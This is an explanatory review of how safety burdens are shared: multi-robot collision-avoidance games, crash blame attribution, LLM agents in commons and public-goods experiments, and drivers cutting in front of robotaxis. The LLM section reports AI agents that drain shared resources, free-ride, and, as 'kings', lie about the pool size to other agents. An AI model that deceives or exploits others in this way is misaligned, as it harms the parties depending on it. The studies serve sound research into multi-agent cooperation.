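The safety guarantee does not account for how sharply a robot can turn. A robot bids when an encounter begins, before it knows how large the total correction will become. Honest bidding is the best strategy only within a single auction. If bids affect later encounters, a robot may have reason to bid differently, for instance to discourage others from driving near it.

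### Equilibria with unequal multipliers

The filters above make corrections one moment at a time, but a planner can treat an encounter as a game over several time steps and calculate a generalized Nash equilibrium for the whole manoeuvre. Standard methods tend to produce equal multipliers. In *Learning Hyperplanes for Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance in Space*, for example, Palafox, Yu and Fridovich-Keil (2023) let spacecraft share their multipliers "to encode shared responsibility".

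*Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* presents a simple way to obtain other equilibria, in which the designer gives each agent a positive factor for each shared constraint. The solver then looks for one common multiplier per constraint. Each agent's own multiplier is the common one times its factor, so a larger factor means a larger burden. In the two-agent example, factors of 3 and 1 give the even split.

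These factors are the reciprocals of Rosen's weights when there is only one constraint. If there are several, the designer can choose a different ratio for each. The method can therefore produce the compromise described earlier, with factors of 9 and 1 for power and equal factors for parking space. The paper calls such solutions "non-normalized" because it uses "normalized" only for equal multipliers.

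The racing example shows why a designer might want unequal multipliers. Car 3 is ahead of car 2 in the same lane, and its objective is for car 1, in the other lane, to beat car 2. Car 3 could stay at position 0.75 and block car 2. With equal multipliers, however, it drives forward to 1.125 and lets car 2 advance to the same point. Every common position from 0.75 to 1.5 is an equilibrium. As car 2's factor grows relative to car 3's, the solution approaches the blocking position at 0.75.

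The paper also proposes choosing the factors that minimize the total cost. In the game described earlier, where two players want 1 and 1/2 of a single unit, the total cost is lowest when they take 3/4 and 1/4, but the paper reports half each because of an algebra mistake. The correct split is the solution with equal multipliers, as expected when each player's cost depends only on its own amount.

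The proof that each solution is an equilibrium assumes convex constraints, but a minimum distance between vehicles is not a convex constraint. Without convexity, the solver may return a joint plan that no agent can improve with a small change, even though some agent could improve it with a large one, such as passing on the other side. Palafox and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions satisfy the equilibrium conditions only locally. They replace the round zone that a spacecraft must avoid with a flat boundary that rotates around the zone at a rate learned from expert manoeuvres. This makes the constraint linear but largely determines in advance which side the spacecraft pass on.

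Two simulated races between two cars show how the factors work when the constraint isn't convex. On a straight track, the cars' paths change gradually with the factor. On a curved track, they switch suddenly when car 2's factor is about ten times car 1's. Car 2 cuts the corner and car 1 takes the wide line on one side of this point, and they swap roles on the other. The factor can thus determine which car goes first, whereas equal multipliers alone do not. But its effect is hard to predict, since, according to the paper, a low factor for car 2 favours car 1 on the straight track and car 2 on the curved one.

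### A robot that does not wait for the human

*Non-Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility* (Pustilnik and Borrelli, 2025) applies the method to a simulated human and robot carrying a 3-metre load. The two must stay the right distance apart and keep the load clear of obstacles. The human's multiplier is α times the common multiplier, and the robot's is 1 − α times it. At α = 0.5 the two are equal, and at α = 0.05 the robot's is 19 times the human's. The controller plans one second ahead, carries out the first tenth of a second of the plan, and then plans again.

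Without obstacles and with α = 0.05, the human walks straight to the goal, and the robot takes a longer path around. At α = 0.5, their efforts are more equal. With an obstacle in the way, equal multipliers lead to a longer and more complicated route, and Pustilnik and Borrelli doubt that a person could follow it reliably.

In the most informative test, the simulated human followed a preset path with random disturbances and never reacted to the robot. The robot still planned as if the human would do its part to avoid collisions. The researchers ran 200 simulations for each value of α.

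| α | Runs without hitting an obstacle | Average error in distance (metres) | Robot's average acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75% | 0.049 | 3.761 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.050 | 3.766 |
| 0.3 | 71.5% | 0.061 | 3.977 |
| 0.5 | 59.5% | 0.097 | 4.072 |

With equal multipliers, the robot plans for help it doesn't get and reacts late. With a low α, it acts earlier, which makes the run safer and reduces the robot's own effort by about 8 per cent, even though it takes on more of the duty. The gap between 59.5 and 75 per cent is too large to be chance, but the differences among the results for the three lower values of α could be. Most of the benefit may therefore come from a moderate shift away from equal multipliers.

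Even in the best case, a quarter of the runs failed. The test also made equal multipliers look especially bad, because the simulated human did nothing to avoid obstacles. A real person might move out of the way, though perhaps less often once the robot proved reliable. Pustilnik and Borrelli plan experiments with people.

### Duty before a crash and blame after it

All of these methods decide who should act before anything goes wrong. *Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from a recorded crash and assigns blame by working out which agents could have prevented it. For every group of agents, the method calculates how likely the crash would have been if that group had acted as safely as possible at a given moment. It then calculates each agent's Shapley value, which is the average reduction in risk from adding that agent's safe action to the group, taken over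 all orders in which the agents could join. These values, scaled to add up to 1, are the agents' degrees of responsibility.

If both robots drive into the corridor and collide, each gets a score of 0.5, because either could have prevented the crash by stopping. The scores would be the same even if a filter had commanded the empty robot to wait and it had driven in anyway, because the method doesn't consider which robot had the duty to prevent the crash.

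Niu and colleagues applied the method to three simulated road crashes:

- A car that hit a stationary pedestrian got 1, and a car driving beside it got 0.
- A car making a U-turn and the motorcycle it collided with each got 0.5, and a third vehicle got 0.
- A car that merged into the path of a truck got 1, and the truck got 0.

The motorcyclist gets as much blame as the car driver, although the car was turning across the road. The truck gets no blame because its only possible action in the model was to keep driving. The results therefore depend on which actions the investigator treats as possible. Niu and colleagues leave out laws and social norms, which would often distinguish between these drivers.

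### What obedient robots cannot show

In the tests of filters and auctions, every robot used the controller that its designers gave it. None could bid strategically, ignore its share of the duty or learn to exploit a cautious neighbour. Even the simulated human who ignored the robot never changed its path to take advantage of the robot's caution. The tests therefore show how each rule works when every robot follows it.

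Dividing the duty keeps the robots safely apart only if each can rely on the other to do its share. Suppose the corridor robots have equal shares, but robot 1 ignores its share and keeps driving at 1 metre per second, while robot 2 keeps to its own half of the permitted closing speed. If they start 3 metres apart, they come closer than the minimum distance after about 1.6 seconds, even though robot 2 has done everything required of it.

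Robot 2 can prevent this by watching robot 1 and taking on the whole condition itself. It then stops at once and gradually speeds up in reverse to almost 1 metre per second. The robots stay safe if there is enough room behind robot 2. A robot that learns from rewards for progress would have good reason to ignore its share of the condition near a neighbour that behaves this way.

Payments might remove that reason, but only if somebody can collect them and make each robot carry out its assigned correction. To test this, researchers would have to let robots learn their own bids over many encounters, charge them for the credit they win and allow them to disobey. Corbin and colleagues fixed the robots' valuations in advance, so their experiment can't show whether the auction would restrain robots that pursue their own interests.

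Some filters don't rely on cooperation. *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2026) presents one for aircraft that must reach their goals while others pursue them. Such caution hinders robots in ordinary traffic. Kim and colleagues warn that robots that treat every neighbour as a worst-case obstacle may become overly cautious or block each other completely in a crowd.

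## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

Agents built on language models can ignore a shared limit, unlike the robots in the earlier tests, which could not disobey their controllers. In a typical experiment, a program describes the state of a game to several copies of a model, prompts each copy to choose how much to take or give, and carries out the choices. The program does not force any agent to hold back for the group's sake.

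### A limit that the agents can break

Many of these experiments use a common pool, a stock that regrows while several agents draw on it. Suppose five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 fish, and whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to 100. If they take 50 in total from a full lake, it fills up again. If four agents take 10 each and the fifth takes 20, the remaining 40 fish grow to only 80, and the group can then take no more than 40 without shrinking the stock again. If the stock falls below some minimum, it collapses and nobody can catch anything more.

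The sustainable catch is a shared limit, but each agent's restraint is voluntary. If the limit is 50 fish, no agent could take a 51st in a generalized Nash equilibrium. Here an agent can take it, which leaves all five with a smaller stock. The limit therefore works like a delayed penalty that falls mostly on the other agents.

The best-known experiment of this kind is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. Its agents share a fishery, a pasture or a polluted river for up to 12 rounds and can negotiate between rounds. Borah (2026) reports in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* that only a few of the models sustained the resource, and that most failures came from poor reasoning about long-term consequences.

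A collapse alone doesn't show why it happened. The agents may have chosen selfishly or failed to foresee that the stock would run out. They may also have wanted to preserve it but failed to coordinate, because none knew how much the others would take.

### Draining a shared energy reserve

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, tested whether such a collapse was avoidable. Each of their four agents needs 10 kWh of electricity at night and has a surplus of 7.25 kWh by day, so it must find another 2.75 kWh, which it can draw from a shared reserve. The reserve starts half full, the level at which it regrows fastest. The agents cannot communicate or see what the others take. The prompt tells them to keep their own supply running and warns that heavy use can reduce future capacity for everyone.

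In each run, four copies of the same model played 24 rounds. There were ten runs per condition and 180 in all. The table shows how far the reserve fell below the level of fastest regrowth, averaged over the rounds. A value of 0 means the reserve never ended a night below that level, and 1 would mean it was always empty. The last two rows show calculated values for purely selfish agents that value each round at 95 or 90 per cent of the one before.

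| Largest possible regrowth per round (kWh) | 13.75 | 11.00 | 10.00 | 9.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Selfish agents, 95 per cent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish agents, 90 per cent | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |

The four agents together want 11 kWh per round, so problems start when regrowth falls below that amount. In the scarcest condition, the reserve ran nearly empty in 29 of 30 runs. To prevent this, the group would initially have needed to cut its demand of 40 kWh a night by only about 1.8 kWh, or less than 5 per cent.

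Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the collapse, because patient selfish agents would have kept the reserve healthy. This comparison is rough, since the calculations assume an endless game and agents that always use the same fractions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that short-term planning, a poor understanding of regrowth and failed coordination would all look the same in their data. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's figure in the scarcest condition from 0.455 to 0.102, which suggests poor forecasting, but it made no clear difference to the other two models.

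The researchers scored each run as a whole, so their results don't show whether some agents saved more than others. The rules did create a risk for careful agents. When the reserve ran short, the program cut every request by the same proportion, so an agent that asked for less received less.

### One agent with the power to take everything

Borah measured differences within groups. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds, and whatever they leave doubles, up to $120. In each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves. An agent that takes a dollar therefore gains 33 cents and loses 25, while the other three lose 75 cents in total.

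In the basic version, all four choose at once and may take up to $30 each. A "boss" has the same cap but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and may take everything that remains. In another version, only the king knows the size of the pool and can lie about it. The table gives the number of rounds the pool lasted, averaged over five runs, for six of the eleven models.

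| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 12 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 12 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| o3 | 12 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A pool can last even when the burden of restraint is very uneven. With GPT-5, the boss took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in every round, but the pool survived because the three workers took less until the final round. This resembles the equilibria in which one agent's restraint keeps the whole group within the limit.

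GPT-4o-mini's king took $72.60 on average in the first round, about 96 per cent of what the others had left, and the pool collapsed. Judging by the averages, the king earned about $25 and each of the others less than $6. Taking so much was selfish, but it was also a bad plan for the king. If the king had taken $15 and the others had carried on as before, the pool would have refilled and the king would have earned about $20 in every round, or more than $240 over the game.

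In separate tests, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions, and all six models scored at least 92 per cent on questions that offered a choice between an immediate gain and a larger long-term payoff. Borah concludes that the ruler's behaviour, rather than faulty reasoning, causes the collapses, and cites a strong correlation between the ruler's share and the pool's survival. But that correlation is almost automatic, since taking more leaves less to regrow. The king's losses suggest instead that GPT-4o-mini didn't apply the reasoning it showed in the tests when it had to act. In the runs that Borah shows in detail, GPT-4o's king took little until the last round and then took a large share, which is much closer to far-sighted selfishness.

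Kings who could lie about the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds. Five of the six models usually understated its size, which encourages the other agents to take less and leaves more for the king.

### Free-riding and punishment

In a public goods game, agents contribute tokens to a shared pot. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave each of seven agents 20 tokens per round for 15 rounds. Their program multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. With all seven agents in one group, each contributed token returned about 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it. In each round, agents could also choose to join a group whose members could spend more tokens to reward or punish one another.

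Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding. None of the four ordinary models did this, but three models trained to reason at length often did: o1-mini in 69 per cent of decisions, o1-preview in 51 per cent and o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting in 30 per cent. The last two figures each come from a single run because of budget limits. o3-mini free-rode in 7 per cent of decisions at its low setting and never at its medium one, so free-riding did not increase steadily with reasoning effort.

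o1-mini's explanations suggest that it chose selfishly. It wrote that contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff, which is correct for a single round without sanctions. Its groups earned just under 40 tokens per agent per round, which is about what each agent gets if nobody contributes. Each would get 52 if everyone contributed fully. The percentages combine all agents and rounds, so they can't show whether a few agents exploited the rest or whole groups stopped contributing together.

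A broader test did not confirm that reasoning makes models less cooperative. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) ran 41 open-weight models through six games, with two groups of five agents and five rounds per simulation. On a scale from 0 for the best group outcome to 1 for the selfish equilibrium, reasoning versions differed from the others by 0.021, with a margin of error of about 0.09. All the models did badly in the common-pool game, where only 0.5 per cent of play came close to the best group outcome.

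In the human experiment that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues copied, participants punished more often than they rewarded, while every model tested preferred rewards. A reward in this game moves a token from one agent to another, whereas a punishment costs one token and destroys three.

Punishment may even reduce contributions. Across eleven models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), contributions fell most in those that spent the most on punishment, although falling contributions could also have prompted the punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) finds slightly lower contributions in games with a punishment stage than in games without one. High contributors tended to attract more punishment, which gives them a reason to stop contributing. The exception was a model with 32 billion parameters,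 which punished low contributors.

### Groups of up to 256 agents

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies as short computer programs, which made it practical to run groups of 4 to 256 agents. The models wrote 9,216 strategies, some under instructions to serve the group and others under instructions to serve the agent itself. Each game lasted 20 rounds. Because the instructions fixed the agents' motives in advance, failures among cooperative programs must have a cause other than selfish motives.

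Such failures did occur. In one game, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes, and each contributor gives up 1. This is the corridor problem on a larger scale, because enough agents must give way but the rule doesn't determine which ones. Cooperative programs often contributed even when half the group was already enough, so groups did best when about half their programs were selfish. In a common pool with 64 agents, Gemini's programs achieved only half of the attainable welfare even when all were cooperative. Poor forecasting or failed coordination must have caused that loss.

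The researchers then simulated 512 users who tend to copy the model and instructions of higher-earning users. The table gives total welfare as a percentage of the range between the worst and best possible results.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | 65 | 4 |
| Threshold of one half | 57 | 23 |
| Common pool | 91 | 15 |

Selfish instructions dominated in the larger groups. In the public goods game, this is partly because the incentive to contribute is weaker in larger groups. A contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of 4 but only 3 per cent in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues report welfare and cooperation rates for whole groups, but not how contributions varied within a group.

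### Equal shares out of habit

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, observed each agent's contribution in a game with a fixed target. Six players start with 40 units each and may give 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, they all lose the units they have kept with probability p. Huynh and colleagues prove that, for p below 1, the group reaches the target in equilibrium exactly when the total is 120 and nobody gives more than 40p. A higher risk therefore makes it rational to accept a more unequal burden. With p = 0.5, only the equal split of 20 each qualifies. With p = 0.9, the limit is 36 per player, so three players could give 36, one could give 12 and two could give nothing. Nobody giving anything is also an equilibrium.

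In 3,950 games with GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, four of the five models gave roughly equal shares at every positive risk. Four models also contributed when the risk was zero and giving could only cost them money. When the researchers asked which plan paid better on average, several models answered correctly for different risks but still gave the same amount, so faulty forecasting can't explain their behavior. Equal shares solved the coordination problem, but the models apparently gave them out of habit, since they hardly adjusted them to the stakes.

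Giving exactly the fair share is risky when other agents in the group may behave differently. If five agents do this and the sixth stops contributing in the last round, the group misses its target and may lose everything. A group that had contributed more than its target required could make up for the missing contribution. When five scripted partners behaved in a way that made every contribution a loss, every model still gave something, and two models kept giving even after the outcome was settled.

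The effect of copying the highest earner depended on population size. Within a single group of six, whoever gives least always earns most, even if the group fails, so imitation spread the smallest contributor's strategy. When agents were drawn from a larger population into random groups of six, the model that gave exactly its share did best at moderate and high risk, because its groups reached the target more often. This doesn't conflict with the result from Willis and colleagues, who increased the size of the groups rather than the population they were drawn from.

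### Deciding who must leave

The burden is most unequal when one agent has to leave so that the others can live. In Rehm (2026), *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 units per round to survive. They can propose laws, written as short programs, and vote on them. In the harshest condition, the lake eventually yields only 28 units per round, enough for four agents. Rehm counts a run as a success if it lasts all 12 rounds and no agent starves, even if the group has expelled one.

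When fish were plentiful, the power to make laws raised the success rate from 52.5 to 75 per cent over 40 runs with eight models, though the gain is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the harshest condition, no group succeeded without laws and only one in 40 did with them. Laws that named a member to expel made up 17 per cent of proposals, but only 1.6 per cent of them passed. In a controlled test, the same expulsion law won 8 per cent of votes when the ballot named the member to be expelled and 55 per cent when the removal would happen later. Seven of the eight models were also less likely to support their own proposals when they turned out to be the ones to be removed.

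Reluctance to expel members isn't the whole explanation, because most groups also failed when they didn't need to expel anyone. In another version, the groups started with 100 units in a common treasury. The shortage was 7 units per round for 12 rounds, or 84 units in total, so the treasury could have fed the fifth agent throughout. The groups just needed to limit their fishing and pass a law to share out the treasury. Only 11 of 40 groups succeeded, ten of them with all five members.

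### From games to deployed agents

A model may act out the story in its prompt instead of responding to the payoffs. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) describes Claude agents that drew supplies from a shared stock. The prompt presented a commons dilemma, but in the program the stock could not collapse and its level affected nobody's payoff. The agents still took very little, giving up their own solvency to protect the stock. The paper calls this suggestive and proposes a control with the same description and arithmetic but no real consequences. Without such a control, restraint in a simulated fishery could reflect the many stories about overfishing in a model's training data.

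Small changes in wording can greatly change how agents behave. In Rehm's voting tests, adding one sentence could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) ran games in English and Vietnamese and found that language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model. Some results are less sensitive to wording. When Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral letters, GPT-4o still sustained the pool and GPT-4o-mini still emptied it at once.

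Newer models have replaced several of those tested, including GPT-4o and o1, and the 2026 studies mostly use small, cheap models. Companies might well run many copies of such models, but none of the results for named models comes from the strongest systems of late 2026. Most groups consist of copies of one model, whereas deployed agents will meet agents from other companies.

There is some evidence that behaviour in games carries over to other tasks. Kumar and colleagues also had their models work in teams that analysed scientific data on a shared budget. Models that put more effort into coordination games produced more accurate reports, even after the researchers controlled for general ability. But those teams had a common goal, so the result is weak evidence of how agents that serve competing owners would behave.

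*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates an agent's preferences separately from how far ahead it plans and how often it errs. Estimates from one game helped predict choices in others, while standard tests of preferences did not consistently predict how agents played. A developer who wants to know whether an agent will respect a shared limit would therefore learn more from watching it play than from asking about its values.

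Deployed software has already overloaded shared resources. Willis and colleagues mention programs that accidentally took some small code-hosting sites offline while collecting training data for language models. The programs shared the sites' capacity, and no rule determined which programs should slow down.

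## How people on the road treat cautious automated vehicles

No controller makes pedestrians and human drivers do their share, and they can learn which vehicles always give way. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to predict that pedestrians would take advantage of such vehicles at crosswalks. Someone who steps out in front of a human driver is playing a game of chicken, because the driver will almost certainly stop but could be distracted or drunk. Suppose the pedestrian values crossing at once at 1 and being hit at −10,000. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if fewer than about one driver in 10,000 would fail to stop, so it is always worthwhile in front of a vehicle that always stops.

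This is the corridor problem with one side's choice known in advance. The car waiting and the pedestrian waiting are both equilibria, but if everyone expects the car to wait, it will, however much its passengers lose by the delay. Millard-Ball compares riding in such a car to driving down a street full of unsupervised young children. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball expects this disadvantage to slow the adoption of automated vehicles in cities. Planners could respond by fencing off the roadway and enforcing jaywalking laws, or by turning more streets over to pedestrians.

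The prediction concerns pedestrians. Drivers are in a somewhat different position, because a cautious automated car may be unable to stop in time when another car pulls in front of it. A driver who relies on it to brake therefore still takes a risk.

### Cutting in front of Waymo's cars

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) looked for this behaviour in recordings published by the robotaxi company Waymo. Each recording tracks a Waymo car and the traffic around it ten times a second for 9.1 seconds. The researchers kept the 25,906 recordings in which the Waymo car drove at 5 metres per second or more for at least five consecutive seconds.

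A program then searched for cut-ins that met eight conditions. The vehicle cutting in had to be moving at 2 metres per second or more and not be classed as parked. It had to cross into the other vehicle's lane within 25 metres of that vehicle, finish ahead of it and end up within 1.5 metres of the lane's centre. It also had to reach a sideways speed of 0.3 metres per second and complete the manoeuvre in 0.5 to 6 seconds. The program found 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in front of human-driven vehicles within 75 metres of the Waymo car.

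In cut-ins, the median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of human drivers. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 7.43 to 7.80 and 9.14 to 9.99, are far apart, but the two sets of gaps overlap a great deal. If one cut-in were picked at random from each group, the gap in front of the Waymo car would be smaller about 57 per cent of the time.

| Gap | In front of the Waymo car | In front of human drivers |
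|---|---|---|
| Under 5 metres | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 5 to 10 metres | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| 10 metres or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |

The first row shows that drivers took the smallest gaps less often with the Waymo car than with human-driven cars, the opposite of what we would expect if they were simply exploiting its readiness to brake. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the car's reliable braking stops such small gaps from lasting. The choice of recordings may also contribute. The Waymo car had to be moving at a fair speed for five seconds, but the human-driven targets did not, so their recordings probably include more slow traffic, where cars move closer together.

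Speed could have explained the whole result, since the median vehicle cutting in was doing 51.7 km/h in front of the Waymo car and 37.7 km/h in front of human drivers. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only vehicles that cut in at 40 to 65 km/h. Most of the difference remained, with a median gap of 7.51 metres across 291 cut-ins in front of the Waymo car and 9.25 metres across 1,007 in front of human drivers.

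This check matches the speed of the car behind but not how fast the car in front is pulling away. The typical vehicle cutting in was 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo car, but only 3.8 km/h faster than a human-driven target. A vehicle that is ahead and faster is widening the gap, yet Alhuraish and colleagues call this larger speed difference a higher "closing speed" and count it as evidence of exploitation. At those speeds, the gap in front of the Waymo car, though smaller at first, would match the gap in front of the human-driven car after about 2.3 seconds. Drivers who are pulling away quickly can safely accept less room, so part of the two-metre difference may be ordinary good judgement.

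Some of the paper's other figures are hard to reconcile. The median minimum distance during the manoeuvre is 12.1 metres for the Waymo car, although the minimum can't exceed the gap at any moment of the same manoeuvre. The median lane change took 0.6 seconds, barely above the program's lower limit, which suggests that the program counted some movements that weren't complete lane changes. The difference in typical gaps is probably real, but its exact size is less certain than the narrow confidence intervals imply.

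### Exploitation or a reasonable expectation

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for the smaller gaps. Drivers may deliberately take gaps they wouldn't take in front of a human driver, because the automated vehicle won't speed up or sound its horn to keep them out. Or they may have noticed that it brakes smoothly and reliably, and correctly concluded that the same gap is safer in front of it than in front of a human driver. The recordings can't show which explanation is right, because drivers would move the same way in either case.

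In the two seconds after another vehicle cut in front, the median Waymo car slowed by 2.4 km/h and the median human-driven car by 1.4 km/h. The burden of one cut-in is therefore small, and a passenger would hardly notice the difference.

The explanation matters more when choosing a remedy. The paper recommends that automated vehicles plan for about two metres of extra room next to other lanes, which would protect them but also leave more space for the next driver to cut in. It also asks whether limited variation in their behaviour could discourage exploitation. In Millard-Ball's game, unpredictability deters people only because it carries some risk of a crash. If drivers correctly expect the vehicle to brake, making it less reliable would make that expectation dangerous.

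Both explanations assume that drivers knew what they were cutting in front of. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) points out that Waymo's Jaguars are easy to recognize because they carry sensors on the roof and sides. But a driver changing lanes may only glance at the car behind in the mirror, and the recordings don't show what anyone noticed. Alhuraish and colleagues mention that the Waymo car keeps a longer distance from the vehicle ahead, and that space could attract drivers who don't realize the car is automated. Comparing the Waymo car with human drivers who leave equally long gaps would help to settle this.

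An earlier field experiment in the Netherlands, which Soni and colleagues published in 2022, addressed beliefs more directly. It was a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a hidden human drives a car that participants think is automated. Participants followed the car more closely and accepted smaller gaps, and some merged abruptly in front of it. Soni and colleagues attributed this to exploitation of its defensive driving. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, caution that such studies provide little evidence about encounters with real automated vehicles, because a person is driving. But the Dutch experiment did establish what participants believed about the car, which the Waymo recordings of real automated vehicles do not. Because gaps were smaller in both, it is harder to attribute the result to the fake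 automation or the unknown beliefs alone.

Other researchers put the effect down to trust. In field experiments that Zhao and colleagues published in 2020, drivers' reactions depended more on their opinion of the technology than on how the car drove. Only those who believed in automated vehicles followed them more closely. Rahmani and colleagues also cite a study by Ma and Zhang in which aggressive and moderate drivers became more aggressive around automated vehicles, but cautious drivers did not. If these findings are right, the average gap combines drivers who changed their behaviour with drivers who didn't, and it could shrink further as trust spreads, even if the cars stayed the same.

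In 2024, Jiao and colleagues raised a more basic doubt about the related finding that drivers follow automated vehicles more closely. The automated vehicle collects the data, so it observes nearby traffic differently from traffic further away. The drivers who end up behind it may also differ from those who end up behind human-driven vehicles. These objections also apply to the cut-in study, because its human-driven targets could be up to 75 metres from the car that recorded them.

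### Cautious and less cautious cars at intersections

If caution invites people to push ahead, they should do so more often around the more cautious of two automated vehicles. Rahmani and colleagues could test this because Waymo and Lyft had both published recordings of their automated cars, and Lyft's drove more timidly. They studied intersections where every approach has a stop sign, so no road always has priority. They found about 2,600 cases in which two vehicles on conflicting paths passed the same point within ten seconds of each other.

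By the researchers' counts, the human driver went first in 40 per cent of 474 encounters with a Waymo car and in 57 per cent of 496 encounters with a Lyft car. These figures don't show who arrived first, so the researchers also calculated at each moment which vehicle would reach the crossing point first if both kept their current speed. Some human drivers were due to arrive second but went first. Judging by the plotted results, this happened more often with Lyft's cars than with Waymo's.

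Lyft's cars also waited longer. When one went second, it reached the crossing point about seven seconds after the human driver left it. The gap was less than five seconds when both drivers were human, and for Waymo's cars, it was about five seconds.

Rahmani and colleagues conclude that drivers "bullied" Waymo's cars less often than Lyft's, probably because Waymo's cars drove more like people. Their braking figures support this only weakly. On average, a Lyft car that went second at a crossing needed to brake at up to 0.65 metres per second squared, compared with 0.61 for human drivers in the same position, and both rates are gentle. Waymo's cars needed 0.39, less than human drivers did. Local driving habits could also explain some of the difference, because Lyft collected all its data in Palo Alto and Waymo collected its data in six cities.

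A simulator removes that problem, because the researchers choose how the car behaves. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment that Yang and colleagues had published in 2025. Fifty licensed drivers from New York City wore virtual-reality headsets and met an automated vehicle at a four-way intersection with yield signs. The vehicle matched their speed as they approached, so both arrived at about the same time. One version always yielded, one never did, and a third used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers to decide when to go. The table, calculated from the paper's counts of 594 trials, shows how often the human went first.

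| Right of way | Always yields | Human-like | Never yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicle | 72% | 45% | 4% |
| Human driver | 81% | 69% | 5% |
| Unclear | 73% | 60% | 6% |
| All trials | 76% | 58% | 5% |

Right of way made a difference of 24 percentage points with the human-like vehicle. It made little difference with the other two, because their fixed habits largely decided the outcome. The vehicle that never yielded went first about 95 per cent of the time even when the human had priority. A hard limit can give an agent the same advantage by committing it to one behaviour.

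Drivers who go first in front of a vehicle that always stops may just be accepting an offer, not exploiting the vehicle. In about a quarter of the trials with that vehicle, the human still let it go first. Fear of a crash also affects drivers less in a simulator, and the participants were young, with an average age of 27.5.

Broaddus and colleagues also fitted formulas that predict a driver's acceleration from the positions of both vehicles over the previous three seconds. Where the right of way was unclear, drivers accelerated earlier towards the vehicle that always yielded than towards the other two. In another scenario, they braked when the yielding and human-like vehicles went first, but accelerated behind the one that never yielded because they expected it to clear the intersection quickly. The formulas' accuracy is hard to judge. All had a mean squared error below 1, but acceleration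 was measured on a scale from −1 to 1, so always predicting zero would also have given an error of at most 1.

### Making robotaxis more assertive

Waymo has since made its cars less ready to yield to other drivers. In WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the reporter Katherine Bindley recalls that when a driver and a Waymo reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo always let the driver go first. By late 2025, a Waymo that arrived first was more likely to take its turn.

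Waymo confirmed that it had intended this. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company, said in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) that it had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick called this necessary for expanding the service in San Francisco and said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. One example was a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck. The rules forbid crossing a double yellow line but also forbid obstructing traffic, and Waymo's cars now go round the truck as a human driver would.

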